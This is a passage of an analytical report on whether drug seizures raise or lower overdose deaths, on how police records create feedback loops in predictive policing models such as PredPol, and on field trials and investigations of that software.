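There are few trials of drug seizures themselves. *The impact of arrest and seizure on drug crime and harms*, a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, found only 13 evaluations of supplier arrests and drug seizures that met its standards. The College of Policing's *Police-led interventions for drug crimes* concludes from that review that nobody can estimate the overall effect, and that individual studies disagree. The shortage of well-designed studies and their conflicting results weaken confident claims on both sides, including Kral and colleagues' claim that no evidence-based approach shows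 a benefit from seizing drugs.

### The national fentanyl shortage

The strongest argument that cutting supply can save lives comes from the recent fall in deaths. In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* that a fentanyl shortage was a major cause of the decline. In *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, Caulkins and Reuter explain that several measures of supply fell when deaths did. The purity of fentanyl powder fell in the second half of 2023 after rising for years, so each purchase contained less of the drug. Counterfeit pills also contained less. The number and weight of seizures fell too, even though federal agents were still looking hard for fentanyl.

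Users also noticed the shortage, and more Americans wrote about a fentanyl "drought" on Reddit in 2023, according to Stobbe (2026) in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*. Canada's fentanyl supply and overdose deaths fell at about the same time despite very different policies, which suggests a cause outside both countries.

The *Science* paper's explanation for the shortage is less certain. Vangelov and colleagues suggest that China restricted sales of the chemicals that Mexican and Canadian producers use to make fentanyl. Reuter conceded to Stobbe that the paper was somewhat speculative, because little is known about what China did. Reuter and Greg Midgette later wrote for Brookings that critics doubt China took effective action before June 2023, when deaths began to fall. But the Drug Enforcement Administration reported in 2025 that many producers in Mexico were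 struggling to get key ingredients.

Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh offer a rival explanation for the fall in deaths. They argue that pandemic conditions had pushed deaths above a long-run trend, and that deaths have since come back down. They found surges in deaths after each of the three rounds of federal stimulus payments, which gave some people more money for drugs. They also suggest that the pandemic killed many of those at highest risk, leaving fewer people to die later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the drug war, finds this persuasive as a partial explanation. It expects producers to get around any shortage, perhaps by switching to nitazenes, a different family of synthetic opioids.

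Two findings suggest that the decline in overdose deaths was not simply a return to normal. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, calculated that deaths in 2024 fell well below the long-run trend, whereas a return to normal would only have brought them back to it. Brookings points out that nearly all of the decline was in deaths involving fentanyl, while deaths from stimulants alone barely changed. If people having less money to spend were the main cause, deaths from cocaine and methamphetamine should have fallen too. A fentanyl shortage fits this pattern better, though other changes specific to fentanyl, such as safer ways of using it, would also fit.

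Even if the argument is correct, it gives little support for street enforcement. In *Study*, a University of Maryland news release about the paper, Driscoll (2026) distinguishes between limiting the chemicals before anyone makes the drug and making arrests once the drug is in circulation. The proposed explanation includes only the first.

### Why a shortage and a street seizure can have opposite effects

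The difference comes down to how much fentanyl people get, how predictable the amount is and how much they can tolerate. Let $T$ be the largest dose a person can survive, $\mu$ the average amount of fentanyl in what they take, and $\sigma$ how much that amount varies from one purchase to the next. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the chance that a given dose is too strong is

$$P(\text{overdose}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

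where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The fraction is the person's safety margin, measured in units of the usual variation. The numbers below are invented, and only the direction of the changes matters.

| Situation | $T$ | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Safety margin | Chance of overdose per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual seller | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.6% |
| New seller, the day after an arrest | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 4.8% |
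| New seller, after several days without opioids | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 9.1% |
| Usual seller, weaker supply nationwide | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| Usual seller, supply recovers after a long shortage | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 6.7% |

Arresting a street dealer doesn't change the average strength of a city's fentanyl, because the wholesaler still has stock and other people will sell it. But the dealer's customers must now buy from someone else, and they no longer know what they are getting. A shortage of the ingredients used to make fentanyl, by contrast, lowers its average strength for nearly everyone, and most people can keep buying from a seller they know.

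A drug shortage doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. Sellers who run low may add unpredictable substitutes, and a long shortage, like a seller's arrest, sends people looking for new suppliers. Deaths fall only if the drop in strength outweighs these risks. According to Brookings, the University of North Carolina's drug-testing laboratory, which has analyzed more than 23,000 samples, considers swings in fentanyl content more dangerous than its average strength. If so, a shortage that made the supply weaker but more erratic could do as much harm as good.

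The last row of the table is the most worrying for health departments now. People who get used to weaker fentanyl lose tolerance, so a return to the old strength becomes more dangerous for them. The recent rises in fentanyl strength and in deaths in parts of the West fit this pattern, although the deaths could have other causes.

Police could keep seizing drugs and still reduce the overdose risk that follows. Del Pozo argues in Brown University's *Fatal overdoses increase after police seize drugs, study finds* that outreach, naloxone, drug testing and offers of treatment should accompany seizures. Ray and colleagues suggest that police tell overdose prevention agencies promptly after each seizure. This needs no forecast, because a department already knows where and when its seizures happen, and a model like PROVIDENT that looks six months ahead could not provide that information anyway. Information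 would flow only from police to health workers, which avoids many of the problems with overdose maps. The outreach team would still have to arrive within a day or so, and people at the scene who have just watched an arrest may mistake outreach workers for investigators.

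## How police records create feedback loops

Police departments that forecast crime use their records of drug seizures and arrests to decide where to patrol next. If officers find drugs mainly in the areas they patrol because of the forecast, their new records will seem to confirm it. Those records then become data for the next forecast, which creates a feedback loop.

### Why drug offenses are the hardest case

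Most drug possession records exist only because an officer was there, whereas most burglary records begin with a call to the police. Victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that police learn about, and officers on the scene account for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). People seldom report drug offenses, because neither the buyer nor the seller wants the police to know.

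Police drug records can rise or fall steeply without any change in drug use. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on prediction in criminal justice, reports that New York City's arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after police began strict enforcement of minor offenses in the 1990s. Police also moved their attention from subways and tourist areas to public housing. The transit police's arrests fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while the housing police's rose from none in 1994 to 3,769. Most of the arrests were in largely Black and Latino neighborhoods. A model trained on the early records would have predicted marijuana use in different places from one trained on the later records, even if New Yorkers had smoked in the same places throughout.

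Policy changes that reduce police stops can also reduce drug records, because officers have fewer chances to find drugs. *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) reports that stops of Black civilians in Oakland, California, fell by 43% after the police department introduced new policies and training.

### Oakland's drug records and a survey of drug use

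To measure how far police records depart from actual drug use, researchers need an estimate of drug use that does not come from police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) made one for Oakland. They started with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of imaginary residents that matches the city's demographic makeup. They used the federal 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid covering the city.

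The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, and the number of users varied mainly with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-White, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighborhoods around International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac next fed Oakland's drug records into an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest sellers of place-based predictive policing software. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks and estimates the crime rate in grid square $s$ at time $t$ as

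$$\lambda_s(t) = \mu_s + \theta\,\omega \sum_{k} e^{-\omega (t - t_k)}.$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the square's background rate, $t_k$ is the time of recorded crime $k$, and the sum covers every earlier crime recorded in the square. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral.

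For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the squares with the highest forecasts for extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the three groups. The algorithm could produce this disparity without data on anyone's race, because the locations of past arrests already reflected race.

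In that first experiment, the extra patrols added no records, so there was no loop. In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes in each square the algorithm sent them to, and added those crimes to the data used to forecast the following days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and other squares then grew larger than it had been without the extra records. Because the 20% is an assumption, the experiment shows the direction of the loop's effect but not how large it would be in a real department.

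The Oakland study did not use predictions that PredPol had given to a police department, as The Markup (2021) points out. Another objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked, Lum replied that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This answer is weaker for sales, which can concentrate on a few corners.

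The survey also covers many illegal drugs, and marijuana was by far the most common in 2011. Its even map of overall drug use therefore doesn't show where people use heroin or fentanyl, and overdose deaths do cluster. Some of the 200-fold gap in arrests may reflect real street markets for harder drugs, but those markets would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain all of it. The second experiment does not depend on the survey estimates being right.

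### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out mathematically when police records create a feedback loop. Their model is an urn containing balls of two colors, one color for each of two districts. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that color. An officer who finds a crime there adds another ball of the same color.

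Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal drug offending, and an officer who visits either one finds an offense half the time. Because of past patrols, North starts with 60 records and South with 40. A department that wants to patrol each district in proportion to its offending should split its visits equally.

If the department always sends the officer to the district with more records, North gets every visit. After 100 visits, North has about 110 records and South still has 40. Nobody has patrolled South, so the department has no new evidence that could reveal the mistake.

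The urn represents a more moderate rule, under which the officer visits each district in proportion to its records. On the first day, the chance of a new record is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ in North and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$ in South. New records therefore arrive in the same 60 to 40 ratio as the old ones. The expected split stays at 60/40 however long the patrols continue, although the two districts are identical.

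Ensign and colleagues show that the split in any single run eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting record counts. With 60 and 40 records, North's long-run share would fall between about 50% and 69% in 95% of runs. With only 6 and 4, the range would be about 30% to 86%. Small areas with few records are therefore especially likely to end up with patrol levels that have little to do with the amount of offending there.

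If crime rates differ even slightly between the districts, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to one district. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the second district ends up with all the patrols, although its fair share is about 52%.

Their proof does not establish how long this would take, and it can take extremely long when the differences are small. If officers found an offense on 55% of visits to South and 50% of visits to North, starting from the same 40 records for South and 60 for North, South's share of patrols would take about 36,000 visits to rise to its fair level of 52%. It would then keep rising, but would take more than 100 trillion visits to reach 90%. A city's patrols would therefore stay near the wrong split for a very long time before concentrating in one district.

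The drift is much faster if the forecast gives old records less weight, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used the two Oakland regions with the most recorded drug incidents and a third chosen at random.

| Oakland region | Starting records | Estimated drug incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
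| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The top region had 87 times as many records as the random region but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. Its fair share of patrols was 57% when paired with the second region and 61% when paired with the random region. In both pairings, the simulations moved toward sending it every patrol within 1,000 days. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when records never disappear, although their formula implies that the shift would then be far slower.

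Another simulation ran PredPol's algorithm for a simulated year, retraining it on the previous 180 days of incidents. Across 300 runs, the share of patrols sent to each region varied widely and did not settle at the fair level.

Lenders face the same problem because they learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes models that both change people's behavior and determine whose outcomes are observed. Retraining such a model on only the observed cases can leave it arbitrarily far from the solution it would reach with complete data.

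### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to count each discovery only some of the time, with a probability equal to the other district's share of visits. In the example with equal offending, North receives 60% of visits, so the department counts only 40% of the offenses that officers find there. It counts 60% of those found in South. The chance that a day adds a counted record is then

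$$\text{North: } 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12 \qquad \text{South: } 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.12.$$

Officers visit North more often, but what they find there is less likely to be counted, and these two effects cancel out. If the districts had different rates of offending, $d_N$ and $d_S$, the two probabilities would be in the ratio $d_N : d_S$ whatever the current split of patrols, so the urn would move toward the true ratio.

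The table shows the expected result after 1,000 visits, starting from 60 and 40 records with equal offending.

| Rule | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit the higher count | 560 | 40 | 93% |
| Visit in proportion to records | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| Visit in proportion, with the correction | 184 | 164 | 53% |

The correction is slow because the original 60 and 40 records stay in the urn and because it discards about half of the new ones. A department could instead keep every discovery and weight each one by 1 divided by its district's share of visits, a method called inverse-probability weighting. An offense found in North would count as $1/0.6$, or 1.67, and one found in South as $1/0.4$, or 2.5.

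When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm in the same way, its forecasts varied widely around the correct level. They did not have to change the algorithm, so a police department could in principle apply the correction to software it had bought.

In practice, the department would need an accurate log of where officers spent time, and it would have to patrol every district at least occasionally, because weighting can't recover anything from a district that nobody visits. The correction also assumes that a visit reveals offending equally well everywhere. If officers in North search twice as many people per visit as officers in South, the corrected records will show twice as much drug crime in North, even if offending is equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discoveries do not match true crime rates, and drug searches are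 an obvious case where they might not.

Even if the correction worked perfectly, it would only match drug patrols to drug offending. There is reason to doubt that this would make users safer, given the evidence from Indianapolis and San Francisco that overdoses rise near drug seizures.

### What changes when people report the crimes

PredPol's main reply was that it did not forecast drug crime. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald, a company representative, says drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods." This defends PredPol's own product but accepts the critics' point about drug records. HRDAG replied that the Justice Department's research arm had asked entrants in a forecasting contest to predict drug crimes, and Isaac reports that a PredPol lobbyist offered such forecasts to San Francisco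 police. Researchers have also built such models, including the one for Chicago that learned mainly from earlier drug-crime hot zones.

A forecast that includes reported incidents is much less likely to run away, because calls keep arriving from districts that officers do not visit. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run share of patrols that goes to the district with the lower crime rate:

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - q\,\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B - d_A)}.$$

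District $A$ has the lower rate. The rates of reported incidents are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the rates of discovered incidents are $d_A$ and $d_B$, and $q$ is $A$'s share of reported incidents. The weights $w_r$ and $w_d$ add up to 1 and determine how much reported and discovered incidents count. The table applies the formula to the districts with rates of 50% and 55%, assuming that residents' reports match the true rates.

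| Weight on reported incidents | Long-run share of patrols to the busier district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% (the fair share) | 52% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasize that reported incidents cannot remove the loop completely, but the table suggests that the remaining error is small when reports are plentiful and accurate. The loop may be a minor problem for burglary, where most records start with a call, but could be severe for drug possession, where there are hardly any calls.

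Supporters of predictive policing also argue that patrols are meant to deter crime. If people commit fewer offenses while officers are nearby, extra patrols could lower a district's recorded crime and weaken the loop. In one Pittsburgh trial, 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies feedback loops in automated decisions, finds that they can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. The effect of drug patrols on bias depends on whether officers mostly deter drug activity or mostly record it.

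Police can also influence the number of calls. Isaac cites research on 26 large American cities, where a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. In Milwaukee, by contrast, researchers estimated that residents of minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer 911 calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

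A forecast built entirely from victims' reports can still send patrols to the wrong places if some communities report less than others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. They chose the city because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people and publishes results for each of 19 districts. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

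Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes to match each district's population and victimization rate, then randomly deleted some to match each district's reporting rate. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, the models picked the 50 square kilometers with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city.

The model that used complete data gave each district about the right number of hot spots, but the model that used reported crimes gave some districts too few and others too many. Usaquén, which had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, received on average 20.4% of the number it should have. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, received 126.1%. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported crimes, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the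 model to select it.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots per district closer to the true number. It did not reliably identify the right areas within a district, because it scaled up every area there by the same factor. Correcting for differences within districts would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. A simpler forecast would not avoid the problem, since a simple moving average of past crimes had much the same errors as the PredPol-style model.

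This simulation has no feedback loop, because patrols do not affect which crimes enter the data. The errors come only from differences in who calls the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25–33% of other assaults. A department would have to measure reporting in its own city before deciding where its forecast underestimates crime.

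### Simulations of Baltimore and Chicago

Recent simulations suggest that the direction of the bias depends heavily on the data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared a PredPol-style model with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping in Baltimore, one using a month of crime records and the other a longer history. Each simulated day, the models placed officers across the city. The more officers a neighborhood had, the more of that day's crimes they detected, and those detections went into the next day's forecast. The simulation ran for 300 days under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents also reported 40% of crimes.

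All three methods produced feedback loops. The PredPol-style model detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and was generally fairer on average. But its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighborhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for short-term hot-spot mapping and three for the longer-term version. A department that replaced its predictive software with maps of recent crime would therefore still create feedback loops.

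When Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, the PredPol-style model shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods, but when they used all crimes, it mostly shifted them toward White ones. The Oakland result may therefore not hold for every crime forecast. The all-crimes result is weak evidence about drug enforcement, because the data include many crimes that victims report. The simulation also treats recorded crimes as all crimes that occurred, applies one reporting rate to every neighborhood, and ignores deterrence.

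Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, simulated patrols in Baltimore for 2017 to 2019, using records of serious violent and property crimes, and in Chicago for 2022, using general police crime records. They divided the rate at which patrols detected crimes involving Black residents by the rate for White residents, so a ratio of 1 means equal detection rates.

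| City and year | Patrols follow the model | Residents' reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2017 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Baltimore, 2018 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Baltimore, 2019 | 15,714 | 0.65 |
| Chicago, 2022 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

The figure of 15,714 arose because the simulated patrols detected almost no crimes involving White residents that year, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. When Barman and Barman varied their assumptions for Baltimore in 2019, the standard settings gave a ratio of about 0.08, while another experiment with the same year's data started from a ratio of 0.51. These results are too unstable to show which group the model would over-police. The ratios based on residents' reports varied much less, which fits the urn model's prediction that reports have a steadying effect.

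This simulation also lacks a full feedback loop, because its model learned each month from that month's recorded crimes, not from what its simulated patrols found. Rebalancing the training data to remove the bias changed a ratio of 0.51 to 3.11, which reversed the disparity instead of ending it.

Auditors can also check police records for distortions before anyone trains a forecast on them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and checks whether each area's reporting profile is consistent with those of its peers. A city can use unusual profiles to decide where a victim survey would be most useful, though they do not show that crimes are missing from the records. Drug crime records for all the peers may share the same distortion, so auditors would also need data from outside the police department.

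### Why overdose deaths are different

PredPol's mathematics came from the study of earthquakes, where it works well because seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats this point to explain why the same method creates feedback loops in policing. Of the records that overdose forecasters use, death records are the most like earthquake data, because a medical examiner investigates a suspected overdose death whether or not police were patrolling the street.

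The feedback loop in the urn model arises mainly because police record crime only where they are sent, but overdose deaths are recorded wherever they occur. More than half of the overdose deaths during PROVIDENT's validation occurred in neighborhoods the model had not flagged, and all of them became data for later forecasts. If the model wrongly ignored a neighborhood, deaths there would eventually appear in the data.

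Enforcement could still affect the data by changing how many people die. If drug seizures raise overdose risk nearby, sending police to flagged neighborhoods would add deaths there and make the next forecast more likely to flag them. If enforcement raised deaths in PROVIDENT's flagged neighborhoods by a hypothetical 10%, from 79 to 87 per half-year, and deaths elsewhere stayed at 100, the capture rate would rise from 44% to about 46%. The harmful response would make the forecast look more accurate, while an effective health response would lower the capture rate, as PROVIDENT's developers recognized. A department that judged programs by capture rate alone could therefore choose one that increased deaths over one that prevented them.

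Policing can distort ambulance data more easily, because people who fear arrest may not call 911. A heavily policed neighborhood would then seem to have fewer overdoses than it does, and a health department might move its services elsewhere just as the danger grows. The drop in 911 calls in Milwaukee shows that residents can react strongly to police conduct, though it covered calls of all kinds, not just those about overdoses.

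Overdose reports entered by police may reflect where officers spend their time. On ODMAP, a heavily patrolled block could therefore look more dangerous than one where friends reverse overdoses with naloxone and don't report them. Prison release records also reflect past arrests, so more drug arrests in a neighborhood may later mean more people returning to it from jail. These people face a real risk of overdose, but a forecast based on their release records would partly reflect past enforcement.

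A health department can check how much police data affect its forecast by running it with and without police-entered overdose reports and prison releases, then comparing the flagged neighborhoods. If a neighborhood is flagged only when the police data are included, outreach workers could find out whether its residents face a higher risk or only more patrols. Later deaths would provide a second check, but the department would need to count them over several years because most block groups have none in any six-month period.

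## What predictive policing did where departments used it

Simulations can show how a forecast might mislead police, but not how officers use it. American departments have used forecasts since about 2011, and researchers and journalists have tested several of them. Most of the forecasts covered burglary, car theft or shootings, so the results are only indirect evidence of what would happen if police received a map of expected overdoses.

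### From crime reports to patrol boxes

The Los Angeles Police Department's computers automatically sent new reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles to PredPol's aftershock model every hour. At 4 a.m. each day, the software recalculated its estimates from the past 365 days of reports and picked 20 squares, 150 meters on a side, for each shift in a police division. Commanders printed the map for roll call and asked officers to "get in the box" whenever they had time between calls, but did not say what officers should do there.

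Person-based systems instead score individuals, usually from their arrest records. Police may then visit or warn the people with the highest scores, or offer them social services.

### Trials in Los Angeles and Kent

The best evidence in PredPol's favor is *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). To test accuracy, the software and a crime analyst each chose boxes, and the researchers counted the crimes inside them while officers were not using them. One analyst in Kent, England, spent three to four hours a day on this, mostly studying known offenders. Los Angeles analysts followed recent crimes more closely. The table shows the share of crimes inside the boxes, with a simple map of the past week's crimes for comparison.

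| Police area | Land inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Seven-day crime map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The software did better in all three places, but a week of crime data is a weak baseline. In the Southwest division, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. It was therefore mostly finding lasting hot spots, which a map of the past year's crime might also have found, but the trial did not test one. Overdose forecasting has the same problem, since a four-year average of deaths nearly matched the best models in Massachusetts and Cook County.

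Kent tested only accuracy. In three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw decided each day whether officers received the software's boxes or the analyst's, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days. Mohler and colleagues then related each day's crimes to the time that officers spent in the boxes:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the number of crimes in division $j$ on day $i$, $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes officers spent in boxes, and $\mu_j$ is the division's expected crime without these patrols. $\beta_k$ is the change in crime for each minute of patrol under method $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. Crime was lower by about one offense for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the software's boxes. At the usual amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, in a division that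 would otherwise have 58. The estimate for the analyst's boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

This does not show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did. The difference between the two coefficients is 0.0005 crimes per minute, with a standard error of about 0.0007. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the software's reduction was larger.

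The researchers also randomized which map officers used each day, but not how long they patrolled the boxes. Officers patrolled the boxes when they were free, and they had less free time on days with many burglaries. Crime and patrol minutes could therefore move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented no crime. A cleaner test is to compare total crime on days with each kind of map, using the counts in the trial's accuracy tables.

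| Division | Crimes per day, software's boxes | Crimes per day, analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the software's days, and chance could easily produce a gap several times as large. The software may still have had a modest advantage that the trial was too small to detect. Officers patrolled boxes on every day of the trial, so this comparison also can't show whether patrolling boxes reduces crime.

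Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and five of the paper's seven authors held stock in the company. Random assignment and blinding the officers protect somewhat against bias, but they do not replace an independent trial.

### An independent trial in Shreveport

Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated such a trial for RAND, a nonprofit research institute, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*. The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own model instead of using commercial software. It divided the city into 400-foot squares and estimated the chance that each would have at least one property crime in the next month. The map showed squares with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red.

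For seven months in 2012, three districts received these maps and overtime money to act on them. Three similar districts used overtime to police places with recent clusters of property crime. There was no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups, though a study of only six districts could have missed a real effect. The districts using the model spent 6% to 10% less on the operations.

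The plan called for monthly meetings to agree on what officers would do in the marked squares, but the meetings never took place, and each command made its own choice. One command, which covered two districts, sent officers to look for people breaking local ordinances, check their records and ask about property crime. Property crime there fell 35% more than in the comparison districts during the first four months. The department then cut the hours for this work, and the difference disappeared.

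The command in the third district told officers to focus on narcotics, truancy and outstanding warrants. When they stopped people in the marked squares, they asked for information about drug crimes. Property crime did not change significantly there. Officers used a map built to prevent burglary for drug enforcement, without needing to change the model or its data. An overdose map would be even easier to use this way, because it already concerns drugs.

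### The test for racial bias in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the software led to biased arrests. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between software days and analyst days. The table gives their total counts for the three divisions, adjusted because North Hollywood had fewer software days.

| Arrests of Black, Latino and White people | Analyst's days | Software's days |
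|---|---|---|
| **Anywhere in the three divisions** | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| **Inside the boxes** | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

The figures for whole divisions are weak evidence about the software, because at least 94% of arrests happened outside the boxes. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled on software days, and the Black share of arrests was higher. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests within each division and found that chance could explain the differences in that share, but with so few arrests, the test could have missed a moderate bias.

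They attribute the additional arrests to the software choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime inside the boxes were about the same in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%. This is a reasonable defense of the officers, who were not arresting more people for the same amount of crime. But residents of the boxes still saw about twice as many arrests as they would have under the analyst's maps. Total arrests did not rise, so the software probably moved some arrests from one place to another.

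The test also can't show whether the arrests were fair to begin with. If police in both arms arrested Black residents at twice the rate their offending would justify, the racial shares would match and the software would pass. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

Their result applies to a forecast built from reported burglaries and thefts. They warn that pessimism may be justified if police instead use data on discretionary crimes or arrests, a category that includes most drug records.

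### What PredPol's predictions looked like elsewhere

PredPol's clients rarely published its predictions, so outsiders could not examine them until Gizmodo, a technology news site, found millions on an unsecured server. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, analyzed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021.

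The fewer White residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict crime there. Low-income households were also concentrated in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for a neighborhood with a 111-unit low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software mirrored reported crime and sent protection to the neighborhoods most at risk. The predictions alone aren't enough to refute this, because some of the targeted neighborhoods may have had more burglaries. But some groups report crime more often than others. The Markup cites federal surveys in which White victims of violence were less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than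 those earning $25,000 or less. Those differences would push predictions toward poorer neighborhoods even if crime rates were the same.

In 2018, PredPol's founders calculated that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than White ones. They also developed a version that spread predictions more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company kept the original because the change would reduce protection in the neighborhoods where people were most often victims. Health departments make a similar argument when they rank neighborhoods by overdose risk, but distributing naloxone does not carry the risks of a police patrol.

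The Markup could not establish what officers did with the predictions. Only one of the 38 agencies, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of data on when officers entered the predicted areas, and those records were sparse. The Markup also compared the predictions with more than 270,000 arrests in 11 cities. The most-targeted areas already had high arrest rates, so the software may mostly have recommended places where police already spent their time.

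Four of the agencies did forecast drug crimes: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. MacDonald said the company told new clients not to include offenses where officers have discretion, such as drug crimes, but let the clients make the final decision. Piscataway's police chief did not recall being told this. Clients could ignore the advice and keep the service, so it did not work as a limit on use.

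### Why a success rate below 1% is hard to interpret

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) also tested the same software in Plainfield, under its new name, Geolitica. The test covered about 23,600 predictions. The success rate was below 1%, according to the introduction to The Markup's *Prediction* series, so fewer than about 236 predictions matched reported crimes.

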